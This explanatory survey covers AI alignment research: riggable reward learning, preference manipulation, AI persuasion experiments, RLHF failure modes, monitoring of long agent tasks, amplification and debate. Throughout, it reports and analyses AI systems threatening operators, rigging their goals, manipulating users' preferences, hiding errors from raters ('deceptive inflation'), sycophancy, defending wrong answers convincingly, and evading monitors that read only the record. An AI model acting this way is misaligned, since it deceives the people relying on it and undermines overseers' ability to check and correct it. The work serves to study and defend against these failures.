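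People can also misuse the answers. A dishonest manager who asks which invoices the auditors rarely check could get an accurate reply from either system. Neither design restricts what readers do with an answer, because both limit only what the system has reason to do. An answer can also have effects that the system had no incentive to cause, as when a forecast of 6 raised a profit from 6 to 7.8.

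Another weakness of the sealed design is that it rewards whatever the operator finds convincing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this favours correct answers only as far as she can recognise them. They don't consider deception in the room very dangerous, because people who later find a fault can try again with more knowledge. For instance, a team could ask for the best argument against the next proposal before accepting it. Trying again works if faults show up early and do little harm, but it is much less reassuring if a faulty plan looks fine for ten years or does permanent damage.

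They also consider that the system might threaten the operator to get a high reward. They answer that it can act outside only through her, so she can defeat any threat by doing nothing after she leaves. The reasoning is sound, but it relies on a frightened person working this out and sticking to it.

### Learning processes that a system can rig

A system with a fixed goal can cause problems through its answers, and the same difficulty arises when a system learns its goal from people while acting on it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process "riggable" if the system's behaviour can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They call it "uninfluenceable" if people's answers only reveal facts that the system can't change.

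In one example, a child will become whatever a parent recommends. The child earns 10 points for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor, and may ask either parent.

| What the child knows beforehand | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | None, since either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
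| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | None on average, but it settles the matter when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks the career by picking the parent | Riggable |

In the last case, the child isn't really learning anything. A purchasing program could do the same by sending every budget question to the most generous manager.

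An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win earns the reward, so the process counts as unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the program has an incentive to make the swap.

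In a small simulated grid world, Armstrong and colleagues also found that a learner may avoid asking. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the learner took the banker's money without asking either of them. Because it hadn't asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so it expected 4.9 points. By the parents' standard it scored −0.1, while a learner that followed what the mother would have said scored 0.9.

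That better learner used the same idea as the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. A system told to pursue the goal written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the system on, writing a new note doesn't change it.

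Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem because organisations often use human mediators to make corrections that nobody thought of in advance. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

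### Preferences that the system can change

The envelope solution assumes that people would have had a definite goal without the system, and that this goal is the right one to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people's preferences change, partly because of the system.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If the system counts Bob's satisfaction at each moment, influencing him produces a net gain from the third step onwards, and by then Bob agrees that the system is serving him well.

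One remedy is to use Bob's original preferences, which works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and even draw him back if he starts to have doubts. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because by then he may confirm what the system has made him prefer.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All of them either allow influence that people may not want or make the system extremely cautious. One permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, the system can then do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematics could describe influence that most people would welcome, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which version of Bob is right.

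These results matter for the sealed operator because her standards can change while she is in the room. The design makes the system optimize only for the current episode, which removes the incentive for influence that increases reward later. Carroll and colleagues show that influence can also increase reward within a single step. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later, and a system that ignores future effects doesn't account for that loss. Similarly, a flattering answer could get a high grade from the operator before she has time to regret giving it.

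### How far AI can move people

A system's incentive to influence its operators matters only if it can influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

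| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among those who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

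Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An organisation could impose similar limits on a system that answers its operators, but this would only reduce the problem, because even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached champion.

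Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Even a correct verdict on the main question doesn't limit what else a system leads its judge to believe, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

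The people in these experiments were paid survey participants, not operators. Nobody had told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and they had no responsibility for getting the answer right. A trained operator who knows she is questioning an AI might be harder to persuade. But she often asks about things she knows little about, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments show what such systems can do when asked, but provide little evidence of how often they would persuade people without being asked.

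The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for an operator who can wait before acting and check the answer with somebody else, but it doesn't help the operator in the sealed room, who has to give the reward before she leaves.

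## Learning goals from human judgements

The operator in the sealed room grades every answer herself. Training a modern system that way would take far too many grades, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model to predict the rest. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*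 (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual process for language models. Developers begin with a model that they have already trained to imitate good replies. Then:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for many different prompts.
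2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. Developers train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

To link scores to choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If *r* is a reply's score, then

Pr(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

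Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The "noisily rational" human in the off-switch game follows the same curve.

The last step maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved. The best possible solution is

trained probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(*r*/β)

A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the model move further from the starting model, so a given difference in score has more effect. Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained on the starting model's replies, and its scores become unreliable for replies very unlike those.

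Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method is designed to reach the same solution, so the same errors in the comparisons should affect it.

### What a good fit guarantees

The guarantee is strong for an ideal rater, who sees everything the system does and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Anyone who knew how often she would choose each option in every possible comparison could work out her scores for the options, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Skalse and colleagues (2023) proved this theorem, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates it.

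In practice, developers have a limited number of comparisons, made by people in a hurry. Learning from ratings therefore guarantees agreement with the raters' judgement only under the conditions in which they judged, and only as closely as the model fits their ratings. If raters had one minute per pair, the model learns what looks good after a minute. If they compared only recipes, nothing ensures that the model's scores make sense for legal advice. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training stops the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, although repeated rounds of judging can cause other problems.

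Whether the raters' judgement was right is outside the guarantee. That depends on what kind of mistakes they make.

### Random mistakes and steady leanings

Suppose attentive raters would choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, but 20% of all clicks land on the wrong reply by accident. Developers then see raters choosing A 74% of the time. If *e* is the probability of such a slip, the general rule is

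observed share − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(true share − ½)

As long as *e* is below one half, slips shrink the difference between the replies but can't reverse it. In the example, the gap in score falls from 2.2 to about 1, and A still scores higher. Developers can make up for the lost precision by collecting more comparisons. To measure a slight preference equally well, they need nearly three times as many when 20% of clicks are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when the choice is easy.

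A steady leaning is a systematic error, and it behaves differently. Suppose two replies have the same content, but raters prefer the one with the more confident tone 62 to 38. The reward model learns a difference in score of about 0.49. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, training changes the odds to (62/38)<sup>1/β</sup>:

| β | Odds of the confident reply | Share of replies that are confident |
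| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 134 to 1 | 99.3% |

A mild preference among the raters becomes a near-certainty in the model. More ratings would only measure the 62% more precisely.

The starting model matters too. If only 1% of its replies were confident, training with β at 0.1 would raise the share to about 57%. If the share were one in 100,000, it would stay below 0.2%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. For any trait that a reply either has or lacks, training changes the share of replies with the trait by

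*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / *Z*

where *p* is the starting share, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the averages of exp(*r*/β) among replies with and without the trait, and *Z* is the average over all replies. The trait becomes more common exactly when *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>0</sub>.

This depends on which group has the higher average score when training is gentle, but a few extreme scores can decide it when training is strong. Suppose half of a model's replies correct a user's mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 3. With β at 1, training cuts the share of agreeing replies from 50% to about 30%. With β at 0.1, nearly all replies agree, because the few that score 3 outweigh all the others. A developer who tested the reward model by comparing averages would have expected agreeing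 replies to become less common.

The harm a leaning does depends on what it conflicts with. A preference for confidence does little harm when the model can answer correctly, since a reply can be both confident and right. But if nobody knows the answer, an honest reply has to be hesitant. Suppose raters prefer honest replies to unfounded ones 60 to 40 when the tone is the same, and this preference simply adds to their preference for confidence. An unfounded confident reply then scores slightly higher than an honest hesitant one, and with β at 0.1, training multiplies its odds by 2.3. Training therefore makes honest replies less likely on questions nobody can answer, even though the raters value honesty.

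### Preferences and mistakes look the same

Calling the preference for confidence a mistake assumes that raters don't really want confident replies. Perhaps they do, since such replies are easier to read. The comparisons alone can't show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make.

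They describe a person by two things: what she wants, and a "planner" that turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. They then suppose that a system already knows what she would do in every situation. For any set of wants, there is some planner that produces exactly this behaviour. For example, if a rater always picks the longer of two replies, all of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
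| --- | --- |
| Long replies | She picks what she wants |
| Accurate replies | She takes length as a sign of accuracy |
| Short replies | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer reply out of habit |

Most people would dismiss the third explanation at once, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a system can't rule it out just by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If all her wants are reversed and the planner reverses them back, the program is only slightly longer than the original. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that she wants exactly whatever she does.

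They also argue that a sensible explanation is likely to be more complicated than these, because it has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such facts. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

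A system that learns from people therefore needs assumptions about the mistakes they make, and it can't infer these from their behaviour. RLHF makes its assumption through the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats inconsistency in raters' choices as error and any consistent pattern as something they want, so the score includes their preference for confident answers.

One could instead ask the rater, or show her that a confident reply was false and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, most of us would call her first choice a mistake. I think that would usually be right, but it assumes that her informed choice better reflects what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the situation hopeless. People often agree about when someone has acted irrationally, which suggests they share assumptions that designers could try to write down. Designers still have to choose those assumptions,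 and more data won't reveal a bad choice.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Even an unbiased rater can judge only what she sees. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model read to write it. Lang and colleagues study a rater who knows what she wants and makes only random errors, but must guess what she can't see. They prove that RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to her, even if another behaviour is better.

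In one of their examples, a program installs software and the rater reads only its log. The program can add a command that hides error messages. If an installation fails with its errors hidden, the log looks as if the program never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the rater, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −6, because she will struggle to find the fault. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log shows nothing, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure.

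| What the program does | How good it looks to her, on average | How good it is, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries and shows errors | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tries and hides errors | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Doesn't try | −0.6 | 0 |

RLHF trains this program to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". It would stop doing so only if, when the log showed nothing, she suspected a hidden failure more than a third of the time. The program need not intend to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever raises her estimate.

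A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical rater assumes the program skipped that step. Training then favours a setting that fills the log with details she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan next steps.

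Their main theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In these cases, if RLHF rejects the best behaviour and selects a worse one, the selected behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

One remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the reward model, so that it uses an empty log to infer what she assumed, not what happened. This approach found the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It requires developers to know what each rater believes about the things she can't see. Even then, comparing logs can't show how much she would mind a program being set to hide errors if a successful installation leaves the same log with or without that setting.

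### More approval without more correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects with real people. They trained small language models, now several generations old, on two tasks: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a short program. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

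Approval rose in all cases, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues also measured the judges' miss rate for wrong outputs, using only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, careful ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, public comparisons of chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
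| Programs, the two simplest automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The careful ratings came from people who had no time limit, so better raters didn't prevent the problem here. The judges also made an effort, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Both the original and trained models made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which those programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the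 full set.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the score was at fault. But the programming score came from automatic tests that only imitated human checking, so the programming result is less direct evidence about human ratings. Judges also had only three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words, and might have caught many of the errors given an hour.

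### Sycophancy

A model is sycophantic if it endorses a user's mistaken view instead of correcting it. Raters seem to encourage this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held even after accounting for how truthful the replies were. Raters may favour agreement both with a user who believes a claim and with one who denies it, so a panel with balanced political views could still have this bias.

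The best-known case is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports users' complaints that the model confirmed obviously false claims and reinforced worrying beliefs. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and released a correction within weeks. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what people preferred. This fits the theory well, though a company's explanation of its own mistake is weaker evidence than an experiment.

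Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that sycophancy should be worse when users rate replies to their own prompts, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer replies that affirm it. An independent rater may not hold that belief. If the suggestion is right, a user's thumbs-up is poor evidence that the reply was true.

They did test how reward models score agreement. They took factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the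 result more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

The reward models favoured correction on most questions, so optimising against them would often have helped. But on a third of the questions, a large share, it would have trained the model to confirm mistakes. Companies' private reward models may be better or worse than these public ones.

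Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the score that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a false belief. They cite work from 2024 in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, which users and models often express indirectly. They also need to know which beliefs are false, which is hardest on the subjects where raters need the most help.

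Jittham tested how six models respond to pressure. They included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all older than today's leading systems. Each model judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. When the user then contradicted the model's answer, average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Even asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers.

The user contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so any model that was right more than half the time would lose accuracy by giving way at random. The results are also somewhat inconsistent. Jittham reports that 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would mean a fall of about 13 points, not 6. The models clearly gave way to users who offered no evidence, but the experiment doesn't measure the resulting loss of accuracy precisely, and it can't show that RLHF caused the behaviour.

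### Could a model learn what the raters meant?

Flawed ratings may still teach a model the right goal. Raters' mistakes are often scattered and hard to describe, while the rule they are trying to apply may be simple. If training favours simple rules, a model might learn "give correct answers" and ignore the mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence for this. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. In experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), strong models trained on labels from weaker models corrected some of the weaker models' errors without seeing the right answers.

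The argument works best for scattered mistakes, which do relatively little damage anyway. Harris and colleagues accept that it is weaker for systematic errors such as sycophancy, because "agree with the user" is also a simple rule and predicts many of the ratings. The strong models in the earlier experiments also copied some of their teachers' errors.

Their own proposal is to tell the model about the evaluators' flaws. During training, each example comes with a description of whoever judged it, such as an evaluator who is easily swayed by the user. When people use the model, it instead gets a description of an ideal evaluator, which it never saw in training. They hope the model will have learned how an evaluator's faults affect which answer is rewarded, and can work out what an evaluator without them would reward.

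They tested this in two small experiments. In the first, they trained a model on political writing with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each piece with its slant. They then asked the model for unbiased writing and had another model grade how evenly it treated opposing sides. The model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for one trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. But the original model, before this training, scored 82.0%. The labels limited the damage from the biased data, but avoiding that data would have worked better. The grading model was closely related to the one that wrote the training texts, which may have affected the scores.

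The other experiment was closer to RLHF. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer, and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Flattery scored higher than honesty when the evaluator was suggestible enough. The labels gave the level of suggestibility, and the researchers later tested the model with a label of zero.

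| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Harris and colleagues repeated the training nine times with each method, and the averages don't show that the runs split into two groups. With correct labels, the model learned to respond to the label in six runs and stayed about as sycophantic as before in the other three.

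The results show that a model can sometimes do better than the feedback it received, but the conditions were easy. The researchers created the flaws themselves, so they could label them perfectly, and the task was simple enough for the model to know the right answer. In ordinary RLHF, somebody would have to notice that raters prefer confident replies, estimate how strongly, and describe that preference in words. If the people writing the labels share the bias and don't notice it, they will leave it out, and the model will learn it as part of the goal.

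## Chains of judgements and how errors add up

A rater who compares two short replies makes a single judgement. Bigger jobs need many, and even a low error rate adds up. If a purchasing program refurnishing an office gets each step right 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right, and less than a 1% chance of getting a hundred right. People can limit the damage by checking a long task at intervals, or by splitting a large question into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

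### How far apart checks can be

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, work out how far apart the checks on a long task can be. They divide the task into units of work, such as one round in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Suppose each unit is right with probability at least *p*, given that everything before it was right. A stretch of *L* units is then entirely right with probability at least *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. If the designer wants this probability to be at least some target *t*, the checks can be at most this many units apart:

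ln *t* / ln *p*

| Chance that each unit is right (*p*) | Units between checks, *t* = 50% | Units between checks, *t* = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

The formula roughly fits one set of measurements. Li and colleagues cite figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people about 55 minutes. If its chance of an error were the same in every minute, it should have succeeded 80% of the time on 18-minute tasks, and METR's figure for 80% success was about 20 minutes. However, this evidence comes from a single model and a mixture of tasks.

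A target of 50% sounds low, but it applies before anyone checks the work. Suppose each check leaves correct work alone and fixes incorrect work with probability at least *q*. With *k* checks, the risk that at least one of them leaves an error behind is at most

1 − [*p*<sup>*L*</sup> + (1 − *p*<sup>*L*</sup>)*q*]<sup>*k*</sup>

Li and colleagues give the example of a 100-unit task with *p* at 95% and a check at least every 13 units, which makes eight checks including one at the end. If each check fixes 99% of the errors it meets, the total risk is at most 3.83%. The same formulas show how much depends on that 99%:

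| Chance that a check fixes an error (*q*) | Maximum risk with eight checks | Maximum risk with one check at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 33% | 10% |
| 50% | 89% | 50% |

The two columns measure different things, so although a single check at the end looks better in every row, Li and colleagues warn against using these limits to rank the two schedules. The eight-check column counts any error that gets past any check, even if a later check fixes it. The table also assumes that a reviewer can repair 100 units of work as well as 13, which seems unlikely if an early mistake has shaped everything after it. A final check cannot restore a deleted database, so Li and colleagues recommend a check before every serious irreversible action. They leave open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile.

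Few human mediators are likely to fix 99% of errors. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. Reviewers might do better when they check a stretch of work, because with these numbers up to half of the stretches contain an error, so they regularly find something. But Li and colleagues note that people who check AI output sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones, which breaks the rule about leaving correct work alone.

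An error that gets past a check can also cause more errors. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and colleagues in which a model's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, although a model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly stable.

### Two runs with the same record

Suppose the purchasing program pays an invoice into an account under a supplier's name. The account may belong to the supplier or to a fraudster, and every message and confirmation the program can read is the same either way. A monitor that reads only this record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Li and colleagues prove this for any two runs that leave identical records but differ in whether the system kept to its goal. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

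Telling the two runs apart requires information from outside the record. The office manager could get it by phoning the supplier on a number she already has. Li and colleagues call the point where such information enters an "anchor". Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. In early 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that didn't exist, and a reader could discover this only by looking for the work.

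The proof applies only where two such runs can occur, and someone has to establish that for each system. It also rules out only perfect certification, so a monitor that reads the record may still catch most problems.

The proof applies equally whether the monitor is a machine or a person. A manager who reads only the program's log is no better off than software that reads the same log, while a program that looks up the account's owner in a reliable register can settle the matter without her. The proof therefore doesn't support the paper's broader claim that human judgement is indispensable. Li and colleagues base that claim on a separate argument that software can check whether a system serves its goal, but only the principal has the authority to set or change that goal.

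They also prove that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. One could build a system that simulates another program and changes its goal if that program stops, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can predict whether a program will stop. This is a reason to keep checking systems while they run. A particular purchasing program may still be predictable, and simulating it for a fixed number of steps shows whether it keeps its goal during those steps.

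### Splitting a large question

Some questions are too big for one person to judge at all. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. People's snap judgements may be poor, and learning from the results would take about ten years. Their method, iterated amplification, works as follows:

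1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Developers train the system to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved system, which can now help with harder questions.

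To save the person's time, developers also train a model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. The key assumption is that a person working with several copies does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since even a slightly better answer gives the system something to learn from. But combining answers involves value judgements, such as how much risk a cheaper tunnel justifies, so the system learns the person's values along with her methods, and can also learn any bias she brings to them.

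Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a fixed program did the splitting, so the experiments provide no evidence that people can split real questions well, as they acknowledge. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each answer depended on several others being right.

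Suppose an answer depends on 100 sub-answers, and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

If three people answer each small question and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong sub-answer falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of any error in the chain falls to about 3%. This takes 300 judgements instead of 100, and these figures assume that the three people make their mistakes independently. If all three share one mistake in ten, the chance of any error is about 12%. If they share all their mistakes, it stays at 63%.

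One wrong sub-answer doesn't always make the conclusion wrong. If the question is whether most of 100 bus routes will get faster, a mistake about one route is unlikely to change the answer. But if the question is whether a tunnel is safe at all 100 points along its length, one mistake could make the answer wrong and lead to deaths.

### What small pieces leave out

Splitting a task can also prevent a person from using knowledge they need. The forum post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* compares this to translation. A good translator relies on knowledge that she can't put into words and can use only when she sees a whole sentence, so she loses access to much of it when she is given fragments. The post argues that understanding what a user means and keeping the user in control also depend on this kind of knowledge, so a system that learns from small pieces will take requests too literally.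 But larger pieces leave more room for material that corrupts the person's judgement.

Paul Christiano accepts that splitting tasks loses some abilities. In the discussion below the post, he distinguishes mistakes of competence from attempts to avoid correction. If a system misreads a request but doesn't hide what it did, people can still correct the mistake. That is enough for a bad furniture order, but less reassuring when the damage is permanent. The post gives the example of an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank without leaving a trace. Christiano thinks a competent system would avoid such an obvious mistake.

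### Letting two systems argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the first system traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to find out which version the company runs.

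According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the original theory of debate suggested that a judge capable only of quick checks could supervise systems that solve any problem in PSPACE. These problems need a manageable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. But the theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and a real honest debater might lose because it can't find the winning reply in time.

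*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. In its protocol, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to work out the answer, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out all its steps. Where a step depends on human judgement, that debater predicts what share of people would say yes. The other debater can stop it at any step, and people have to answer a question only when that happens.

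For example, a researcher might ask for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. The second debater objects, and the raters then look at that study alone. If close to three quarters of them see the flaw, the first debater wins.

### How sensitive the answer is to its judges

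The first debater's predictions are never exactly right, and small errors over thousands of steps could change the result. The theorem therefore requires the task to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if the chance of a yes shifts by at most *d* on every human question, the chance that the final answer is yes shifts by at most *K* × *d*. If *K* is 5, a shift of at most 2 percentage points on every question shifts the chance of a final yes by at most 10 points.

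Suppose two tasks each involve 100 human questions. In the first, the final answer is yes only if every answer is yes, and people would always say yes. If the chance of a yes falls by one percentage point on every question, the chance that the final answer is yes falls from 100% to 37%. *K* is 100 for this task. In the second task, the majority of the answers decides, and people say yes to each question 90% of the time. A one-point shift on every question then makes almost no difference to the final answer, and *K* is about 2.

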